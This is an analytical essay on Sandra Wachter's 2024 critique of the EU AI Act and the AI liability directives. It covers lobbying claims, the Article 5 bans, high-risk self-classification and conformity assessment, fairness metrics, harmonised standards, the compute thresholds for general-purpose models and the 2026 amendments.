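# Sandra Wachter's 2024 essay on loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI liability rules

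## The essay, the laws it examines and how they were negotiated

*Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) is an essay by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter on how the European Union regulates artificial intelligence. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which she leads, Wachter is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the institute and holds a Humboldt professorship at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. The essay appeared in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology (volume 26, issue 3, pages 671 to 718). Oxford's publication record dates it to 12 August 2024, eleven days after the AI Act entered into force.

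Wachter argues that technology companies and member states lobbied to weaken the AI Act and largely succeeded. In her view, this led to too much self-regulation and self-certification, weak oversight, and wide exceptions for companies and public authorities. She also argues that two directives on liability would leave most victims of AI without compensation, because so much of the harm is immaterial (discrimination or loss of privacy, for example) or purely financial. The essay ends with proposed fixes. A reader can accept her reading of the legal text but doubt her account of how it came about, since a rule may be weak without any lobbyist having weakened it.

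The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its rules are binding, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly published ethics guidelines and other non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act applies to providers, who develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, and to deployers, such as employers or banks, who use one professionally. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell there or if people use their systems' output there.

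Lawmakers sorted AI systems by risk. The top tier is a handful of practices that Article 5 prohibits. The next is high-risk systems, which a provider may sell only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device or toy, or if its use appears in Annex III, which lists eight areas including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Chatbots and deepfake generators are subject to lighter disclosure duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. Most other systems have no obligations under the risk tiers, although their providers may sign up to voluntary codes. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and are used in products such as ChatGPT, have separate rules.

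The two liability laws are directives. Unlike a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, a directive sets a result that each state must write into its own law, so details can vary by country. The Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024 to cover software and AI, makes producers pay for damage from defective products. The AI Liability Directive was a 2022 proposal to make it easier to bring claims against people whose fault caused the damage, but the Commission later abandoned it.

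### From proposal to adoption

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. Each prepares its own amended version. Negotiators from both then meet privately, with the Commission present, to agree on a single text in a process called the trilogue. If they agree, Parliament and Council vote on the text, normally without changing it further.

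The AI Act took a little over three years to pass. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, a Council draft followed in November 2022 and a Parliament draft in May 2023. Negotiators reached political agreement on 9 December 2023, and the formal votes came in spring 2024. Wachter gives the December date when she discusses the bans, but in her chapter on general-purpose models she puts the agreement in October 2023. The error matters a little because the text was still open when the governments objected in November. Their objections were part of the bargaining, not an attempt to go back on a deal, as the October date would imply.

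The deadline also shaped that bargaining. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, which is responsible for advancing legislation, until the end of 2023. It wanted a deal before Belgium took over, partly because it feared Belgium would shelve the AI Act. The final session lasted thirty-six hours and, Wachter writes, left many lawmakers unsatisfied.

Trilogues leave little public record. Comparing the opening positions with the final text shows what changed, but not who gave way or why. A claim that lobbying caused a particular change has to rest on leaks, press reports and documents that journalists obtain. Wachter relies mainly on press reports, many from the Brussels news outlet Euractiv.

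### The evidence on lobbying

Her strongest example concerns general-purpose models. In November and December 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly tried to remove most of the rules on such models and threatened to vote against the whole Act. Wachter attributes their opposition largely to lobbying by Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two companies that many Europeans hoped would rival OpenAI and Microsoft. The governments argued that regulation could stifle the newcomers, deepen Europe's dependence on the United States and entrench American firms. Wachter concludes that this argument succeeded in weakening the rules. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which she thinks made an independent European alternative less likely.

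Reuters reported at the time that the three governments took this position. How much they won is less clear. The final Act still puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models and extra duties on providers of the most capable ones. The concessions Wachter lists are a focus on transparency instead of liability, a preference for codes of conduct, and the division of models into tiers. The extra duties start at an amount of training computation that, by her count, left out Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Mistral's Nemo. This suited both companies, and it is consistent with either successful lobbying or an ordinary compromise in which Parliament kept binding rules and the three governments won relief for smaller developers.

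The Microsoft partnership weakens the case for protecting a European champion, but it came eleven weeks after the political agreement, so it is not evidence of why ministers acted as they did.

There is independent evidence of lobbying by larger companies. In June 2023, Time magazine reported, from documents obtained from the Commission, that OpenAI had pressed EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. Some of the changes OpenAI wanted later appeared in Parliament's text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted the meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 and found that more than four-fifths were with industry. The number of meetings is evidence of access but doesn't establish influence. The documents Time obtained are stronger evidence of influence because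 they show OpenAI requesting a change that later appeared in the text, although it was not the only company making that request.

In her abstract, Wachter calls self-regulation, self-certification, weak oversight and the broad exceptions all "the product of this lobbying", but her essay does not support so wide a claim. She writes that lobbying might explain the rule that lets providers judge their own Annex III systems not to be high-risk, but that this "remains speculative at this point". She reports that Parliament and the Council pushed for the rule despite criticism from Parliament's own legal office. She also observes that the question of requiring outside checks, rather than letting providers certify their own high-risk systems, did not resurface in the negotiations. If so, lobbying during the negotiations can hardly have removed such checks. Companies may have persuaded the Commission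 before it published the proposal, but she offers no evidence of that. She documents no lobbying on the liability directives either, though the abstract does not blame lobbyists for those.

Wachter also uses the word "lobbying" too broadly, applying it to member states as well as companies. Member states help make the law through the Council, one of the EU's two legislative bodies, so a government that holds out for wider police powers is legislating. *The global implications of the limitations and loopholes* (Wachter, 2024), a summary that her institute published a week after the essay, lists "political timing pressures" alongside lobbying, which is closer to what she documents. Company lobbying probably helped to soften the rules on general-purpose models, but the cause of most of the other weaknesses she finds remains open.

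### Rights that the negotiations added

Negotiation also strengthened the Act in places, which does not fit easily with an account of steady dilution. The Commission had drafted it as a product-safety law that gave individuals no way to complain, and the EU's data protection authorities criticised the omission in June 2021. Parliament then proposed individual rights, which survived into the final text. Wachter welcomes these rights, citing Articles 85, 86 and 99(10), but her summary of the articles needs some correction against the text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

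Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. This is broader than the right Wachter describes, which is for people whom the system affects. A campaign group, for example, could complain on behalf of people who don't know that software assessed them. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and does not have to open a case.

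Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Wachter and two colleagues had argued in 2017 that EU data protection law contained no such right. The Article 86 right covers only Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, but need not explain how the system reached its output. The right does not apply if the provider has concluded that its system is not high-risk.

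Wachter is probably too generous about Article 99(10), which requires judicial remedies and due process when an authority uses its powers to impose penalties. This most obviously benefits a company facing a fine. Someone whose complaint the authority has ignored would struggle to rely on it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the first law to amend the Act. It left Articles 85 and 86 and the safeguard in Article 99(10) unchanged, but allowed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to act on Article 85 complaints about the systems it oversees. It also postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to December 2027, so Article 86 may have little practical effect before then.

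### The bans in Article 5

The bans were the other point on which the Act nearly failed, and their wording reflects the compromise. Wachter remarks that "prohibited" is somewhat misleading, given the exceptions. The 2024 text contains eight bans, and nearly all of them leave similar practices lawful.

| Banned practice | What remains outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Cases where significant harm is neither caused nor likely |
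| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Cases where significant harm is neither caused nor likely |
| Social scoring of people over time | Scoring that leads to no unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context treatment |
| Predicting that a person will offend, solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts about a crime |
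| Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses there; every other setting |
| Inferring race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data; some police uses |
| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and serious suspects, and responses to imminent threats; identification from recordings |

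Police use of biometrics was the most difficult issue in the negotiations. France led the push for looser rules, and Wachter suggests that it may have had the 2024 Paris Olympics in mind, where it planned to use AI to detect threats. The exception for live identification is narrower than her one-line summary implies. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each deployment, though in emergencies approval can come afterwards. Police may also run the same software on recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not forbid.

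The other two bans that concern Wachter most are narrowly worded. The ban on predicting crime applies only to assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality, so a police force can avoid it by adding other relevant evidence. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and classrooms. Wachter cites research that such software has little or no ability to measure emotion objectively. If that is right, it is hard to see why border guards should be allowed to use it when employers are not.

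Wachter also regrets that negotiators discussed but dropped a ban on exporting prohibited AI systems. Article 5 does not stop a European company from selling a banned system to a buyer outside the EU. She compares this with EU proposals of the same period on forced labour and on companies' duties in their supply chains, which aimed to stop firms from profiting from abuses, and thinks an export ban would have fitted well beside them. EU export controls on surveillance technology cover part of this trade, but they do not follow Article 5's list of banned systems.

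Wachter argues for wider bans partly on grounds of accuracy, writing that remote biometric identification returns false matches "some 80 percent of the time". Her source is Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, writing about live facial recognition. The figure makes sense as the share of alerts that flag the wrong person, not as the share of all scanned faces that the software gets wrong. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are on a police watchlist, and the software finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every 2,500 of the others. That makes nine correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 82 percent of the alerts are false, although the software has misjudged only 41 of the 100,000 people.

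Official tests measure the error rate per face. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by two police forces in 2023. At one common setting, with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the software gave about one false alert for every 6,000 people who passed and recognised roughly nine in ten of the people it was looking for. At looser settings, false alerts fell more often on Black people. Wachter's phrase "abysmal accuracy rates" is therefore wrong about the software as tested. The share of alerts that are false still matters for policy, since each false alert may lead an officer to stop an innocent person. Her other source on this point, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task. She would do better to rely on her objection based on privacy and the freedom to protest, because it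 does not depend on error rates and would apply even more strongly to a system that never made a mistake.

Wachter proposes a broad ban on emotion recognition, starting with immigration and criminal justice, and full bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition in criminal justice. She points to the Commission's duty to review Article 5 every year, but the Commission cannot add bans to that article itself, so every new ban needs a new law. It can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a measure that changes certain details of a law without a full legislative procedure.

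Such a law came in 2026, with two bans that she had not proposed. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) gathered in March, Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the whole package. Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The bans took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

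The new bans apply to providers of apps built to produce such material, and also to providers whose systems can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, if they have not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The European Union's amending law mentions refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Deployers violate the bans only if they use a system in order to make the material. A person who does so for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, though national criminal law may still apply. Wachter had listed sexually exploitative output among the harms that existing law handles badly, so the additions address one of her concerns. Lawmakers did not change the original eight bans or their exceptions, including those for the police.

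## How providers of high-risk systems assess themselves

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A provider whose product appears on the Annex III list may decide for itself that the product is not high-risk. If the product is high-risk, the provider usually certifies its compliance too. Two hiring tools show how this works. One is a CV parser, which copies degrees, skills and past employers from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The other is a ranking tool, which compares CVs with a job description, scores the candidates and lists the best matches first.

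### From Annex III to the filter

Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment section covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates. Both tools fit that description. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A clause excluding recruitment does not change that purpose if the company markets the tool for recruitment. Leaving the final choice to a human recruiter does not change it either.

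Under the Article 6(3) filter, a listed system then no longer counts as high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below follow or adapt those in the draft.

| Condition | A hiring tool that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Schedules interviews | Scoring applicants or marking information as more or less useful |
| Improves the result of a completed human activity | Tidies the wording of a recruiter's finished report | Reaching a materially different result |
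| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Audits anonymised hiring decisions for inconsistency | Replacing the earlier assessment without proper human review |
| Performs a preparatory task | Puts degrees into standard categories | Recommending or evaluating a candidate |

The CV parser qualifies for an exemption. The European Commission lists almost exactly this tool as exempt, although it calls the work a narrow procedural task while citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The error doesn't change the result, because a system needs to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt. But the parser would lose its exemption if its search function sorted candidates by suitability, or if the provider sold it as one component of the ranking tool, because the Commission would then treat the two as a single system. The Commission's *AI Act* web page gives "CV-sorting software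 for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. A small provider could easily misread this example, which is correct only for software that sorts people rather than just information.

The ranking tool fails all four conditions, since scoring candidates is the assessment itself. Even if it met one, it would still be high-risk, because a listed system that profiles people can never use the filter. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by their suitability for a job clearly fits that definition.

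Wachter calls the exemptions "very vague and far reaching". She mentions the profiling rule but gives it too little weight. Much of Annex III concerns judgements about individuals, such as whether they will repay a loan or commit a crime, and a system that makes those judgements from personal data cannot use the exemptions. The Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. On its reading, a provider must show that its system fits one of the conditions, whereas Wachter's account suggests that the provider can simply argue that the system is harmless.

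That reading is provisional. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines, and took comments until 23 June. No final version had appeared by late November. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Checks on the provider's classification

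The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. The Council's 2022 draft exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's 2023 draft exempted those that posed no significant risk, but providers had to notify the authorities, who then had three months to object. The final text kept an exemption despite criticism from Parliament's lawyers, but dropped the notification requirement. A provider now writes an assessment, registers the system in an EU database and can start selling it at once.

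The assessment must describe the system's purpose and explain which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. Wachter objects that the public cannot see this document and that authorities may lack the time and money to test providers' claims. The Act's 2024 text does require a public entry naming the condition and briefly summarising the reasons, except for law enforcement and migration systems. The provider writes this summary and it offers limited information, but a journalist or a rival company can use it to start investigating.

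Under Article 80, an authority that suspects a provider has wrongly classified a system can examine it once it is on the market and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Registration matters because the authority first has to know that the system exists. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers classify as not high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept the requirement. Without it, authorities would have had to rely largely on complaints, and someone rejected by a misclassified tool may never learn that it played a part in the decision.

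No good measure exists yet of how many systems escape high-risk status through the filter. Providers do not have to classify Annex III systems until December 2027, so the database cannot be used to count them. The nearest figure is from 2023, when appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, compared 106 company systems with the draft law. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk, 42 percent not high-risk and 40 percent unclear. Those results predate the final filter and are evidence that the categories were unclear, not that companies were evading them.

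### Data, bias and fairness metrics

The ranking tool must comply with Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Wachter concentrates on Article 10, which requires the provider to use training and test data that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it.

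Wachter objects that the Act does not define bias, say how to measure it or set an acceptable level. The Act does narrow the term slightly, to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. But discrimination law has no formula either. For example, a hiring practice that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, which courts decide case by case.

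Software developers have formulas for measuring fairness, called fairness metrics. In 2021 Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell compared twenty popular ones with European and British discrimination law and concluded that thirteen fall short of it. Those thirteen treat past decisions as a neutral baseline and test whether the model reproduces them equally well for each group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied for jobs, and managers rated 40 of the men and 20 of the women suitable. A model trained on those ratings selects 30 of the 40 men, 15 of the 20 women and nobody else. It therefore selects 30 percent of the men who applied but only 15 percent of the women, and if the managers were prejudiced, its selections reflect that prejudice. The model would still count as fair under one common metric, because it selects 75 percent of the candidates rated suitable in each group. A metric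 that compares selection rates would reveal the gap but not whether it is unlawful, because the men may have been better qualified.

The figure of thirteen depends on the authors' view that discrimination law aims to correct inherited inequality, not just to avoid adding to it. The figure does not come from court rulings on the metrics. It also counts each metric once, regardless of how many developers use it. Even so, a provider could follow common practice, report a good result and still leave its customers open to discrimination claims.

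Wachter also warns of "leveling down", where a developer makes a model fair by making it worse. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of cancers in one group of patients and 80 percent in another, and the developer cannot raise the lower figure. The developer can still equalise the two by cutting the first to 80 percent. For every 1,000 people with cancer in the first group, the model would then miss 100 more cases, and the second group would gain nothing. Requiring a minimum detection rate for every group would remove the incentive to do this. The problem is less serious in hiring, because an employer with ten interviews to offer will probably still offer ten, so a place that one group loses usually goes to another, although the hiring tool may still choose candidates less well overall.

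Wachter proposes that providers publish a summary of their bias tests and of what they did about the results. She would also have the law presume that a system is biased until its provider proves otherwise. Publication is easier to defend because, under existing EU law, a rejected job applicant must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, and published tests could supply those facts. The presumption is harder to apply. If, as Wachter writes, "there is no such thing as unbiased data", no provider could rebut it until someone had chosen a metric and a threshold, and the Act specifies neither.

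The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made testing for bias easier but did not settle this. To find ethnic bias, a developer may need data on people's ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect bias in exceptional cases. The amendment extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, under the same safeguards.

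### Harmonised standards

At the European Commission's request, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards that are supposed to fill in such details. The standards are voluntary. But once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, as the Commission explains in its request to the two bodies.

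Wachter doubts that standards bodies are suited to writing these standards. Industry representatives fill most places in the working groups, and civil society organisations are observers without a vote. Standards bodies are used to technical questions, but how large a gap between men and women is acceptable is a political question. She expects the standards to leave such questions unanswered.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to the first AI Act standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), but contributors do not necessarily have a vote. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards are developed.

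Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if, for example, the standards bodies miss a deadline or their standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption of compliance as the bodies' standards. This power is a good answer to Wachter's complaint about democratic legitimacy, provided the Commission is willing to use it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules.

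The Commission wanted the starting date to depend on when standards were ready. Parliament and the Council instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. They cited late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market before the cut-off date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The delay matters more to a job applicant in 2026 than any weakness Wachter found in the wording, because the rules will not yet apply.

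Only one standard is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standards on data and bias are still in development, so Wachter's prediction about them remains untested.

### The conformity assessment and the CE mark

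Before selling the ranking tool, its provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act. For Annex III systems outside biometrics, the provider does this internally, and no outsider has to examine the tool. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks the technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool and attaches the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU law. Wachter considers this a major loophole because companies help to write the standards and then testify that they have met them.

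She also thinks it uncommon for the EU to let companies classify their own systems without central approval. The EU approves many medicines centrally, but it lets manufacturers of most electrical appliances certify their own products, and the Act follows that approach. Appliances can be easier for outsiders to check than AI systems, however. A laboratory can buy a toaster and test it for electric shocks, but bias in a ranking tool may appear only across thousands of applicants, whose data the laboratory does not have.

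The rules for biometric systems are stricter than Wachter indicates. She writes that these systems no longer have to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do such checks. Under Article 43(1), that is true only if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications. If none exist, or the provider follows them only in part, it must use a notified body.

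Wachter contradicts herself on whether outside checks could become compulsory for the other Annex III systems. On page 693 she writes that the binding text offers no way to require third-party assessment in future, but on page 714 she proposes requiring it, citing the Commission's powers under Article 43(5) and (6). Page 714 is correct, because Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to these systems through a delegated act. The Commission must first consider how well internal checks prevent harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is a serious obstacle for now, because the amending law cites delays in setting up conformity assessment in the member states. The Commission could therefore legally adopt Wachter's reform, but could not sensibly impose it on every Annex III provider at once.

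### What the employer must assess

A company that buys the ranking tool becomes its deployer and must oversee the tool, monitor its performance and keep records. It must also tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Wachter omits this duty when she describes deployers' obligations as very limited.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private operators of public services, and other private companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. A private employer such as a supermarket chain therefore does not have to carry one out when it uses AI to hire cashiers. A city council using the same tool would have to describe how it will use the tool, whom it may harm and how staff will oversee it, and then report to the authority. Wachter's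 statement that the duty does not cover AI in employment and education is too broad, since public employers and state schools are covered.

She also doubts that such assessments would achieve much in private companies, because fundamental rights mainly restrain the state. But discrimination and data protection laws also bind private employers. Data protection law will usually require an employer to carry out an impact assessment before using profiling to choose among applicants, and that assessment must consider risks to the applicants' rights. These laws therefore narrow the gap left by the exemption in Article 27, although the employer does not normally have to publish the data protection assessment or send it to an authority.

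### A longer list or lighter duties

Wachter wants Annex III to also cover media, recommender systems, science and academia, chatbots, generative AI, pricing algorithms, and most of finance and insurance. She suggests that the Commission add these by delegated act, but it cannot do so for several of them. Article 7 lets it add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. It could perhaps add other kinds of insurance under essential services, but a new area such as media or science would need legislation. The Commission can also amend the four conditions of the filter by delegated act, so it could correct an exemption that proved too generous.

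Other critics, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, think the high-risk rules already demand too much. For example, the 2021 proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any large dataset is, and lawmakers later added "to the best extent possible". The amending law gives this view some support, since in it the European Parliament and Council describe the compliance burden as heavier than expected. They also extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

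This criticism is compatible with Wachter's. A careful provider that cannot tell what Article 10 requires may pay for legal advice and several rounds of testing, while a careless one checks a single convenient metric and signs the declaration. A clear threshold for bias would save the careful provider money and make it easier for an authority to catch the careless one.

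## Rules for general-purpose AI models

A company that sells a CV-ranking tool may have built it on a model rented from OpenAI or downloaded from Meta. The Act's high-risk rules then apply to the tool, while a separate chapter covers the model. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this chapter, and three governments tried to cut it back in late 2023. Wachter thinks the final rules for these models are too weak in almost every respect.

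### Duties in the two tiers

Article 53 sets the lower tier of duties, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the technical documentation, but the public cannot. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. Wachter writes that these providers are exempt, without limiting the exemption to documentation.

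The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test of which models count as general-purpose. Training must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and the model must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcription, does not count.

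Article 55 adds the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training starts. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason.

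### Which models cross the threshold

For typical large language models, the guidelines accept 6 × parameters × training tokens as an estimate of training computation. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments that the model learns from. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta has published the parameter and token counts for two models that Wachter names.

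| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Nearly four times |
| Llama 3, 70-billion version | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Just under two-thirds |

The smaller model would have passed the threshold if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. That amount is no longer unusual. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens.

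Wachter expected GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1 to exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although only the largest of Llama 3.1's three versions does. She placed Anthropic's Claude below it. Outside estimates put Claude 3 Opus, released five months before her essay, above the threshold, but Anthropic has since written that such estimates tend to be too high. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act but does not appear to have done so.

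### Objections to the threshold

Small models also invent facts, leak personal data and produce bigoted text. Wachter's example is Aleph Alpha's Luminous, which fell below the threshold and, as the German newspaper Die Zeit reported, produced racist and sexist output. Recital 110 of the Act supports her argument by listing harmful bias and disinformation among the systemic risks. But the binding definition confines systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and the Commission may adjust the threshold only to keep it in line with the state of the art. If the Commission lowered the threshold to catch every model that can produce sexist text, as Wachter's proposal implies, a provider would have a good case that the Commission had exceeded its powers, so a reform that broad probably needs a new law.

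Efficiency gains are a more serious problem. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same performance. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when Wachter's essay appeared would take about 2.8 × 10^23 two years later, not far above the level at which a model counts as general-purpose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some of the best models are therefore less than ten times above the 10^25 threshold, and with sixfold annual gains another developer could match them with a model below the threshold within about fifteen months. The sixfold figure may not hold, but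 a slower rate would only delay this by a year or two.

Wachter is right that the 10^25 FLOP threshold will go out of date, but she treats it as more decisive than it is. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however little computation it took. A developer that deliberately stops just short of the threshold, as she fears some will, still has the upper tier's duties if its model is capable enough. It escapes only the duty to notify, which for now depends on computation alone, so the Commission would have to find the model itself. The guidelines also tolerate a 30 percent error in the estimate of computation, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

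Wachter calls training compute "unworkable" as a proxy for danger or capability. It is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas testing what a model can do requires the finished model. A compute threshold works tolerably well for flagging models that may need closer scrutiny, provided that someone keeps it up to date.

The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent to the most advanced ones, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, data, benchmark results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation with a formal alert. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Designation is slower than the presumption because the provider's extra duties start only when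 the Commission informs it of the decision.

Wachter proposes a fixed number of users as another way into the upper tier. Annex XIII already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there, but it gives no figure for ordinary users. The business-user figure is only one criterion among several and does not establish systemic risk by itself, as her threshold would. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules from 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission could write a similar number into the annex. That would work much better for ChatGPT than for Llama, because people use models through products, and a provider that lets anyone download its model cannot count the people using it.

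### Distilled and modified models

Wachter asks how the Act applies when a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. The Act does not address this explicitly. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the computation it uses to generate the training text, unless that text is publicly available, but not the computation that trained the large model.

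Suppose a company uses the largest Llama 3.1 model to write a trillion tokens, keeps them private, and trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP (two per parameter per token), and training the small model takes about 0.5 × 10^23. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold, because it excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model.

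The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason for taking this broad view. One legal commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), counts the original model's computation toward that of its smaller variants. That fits the broad view but is hard to reconcile with the rule that excludes the large model's training, so a developer could argue for either reading.

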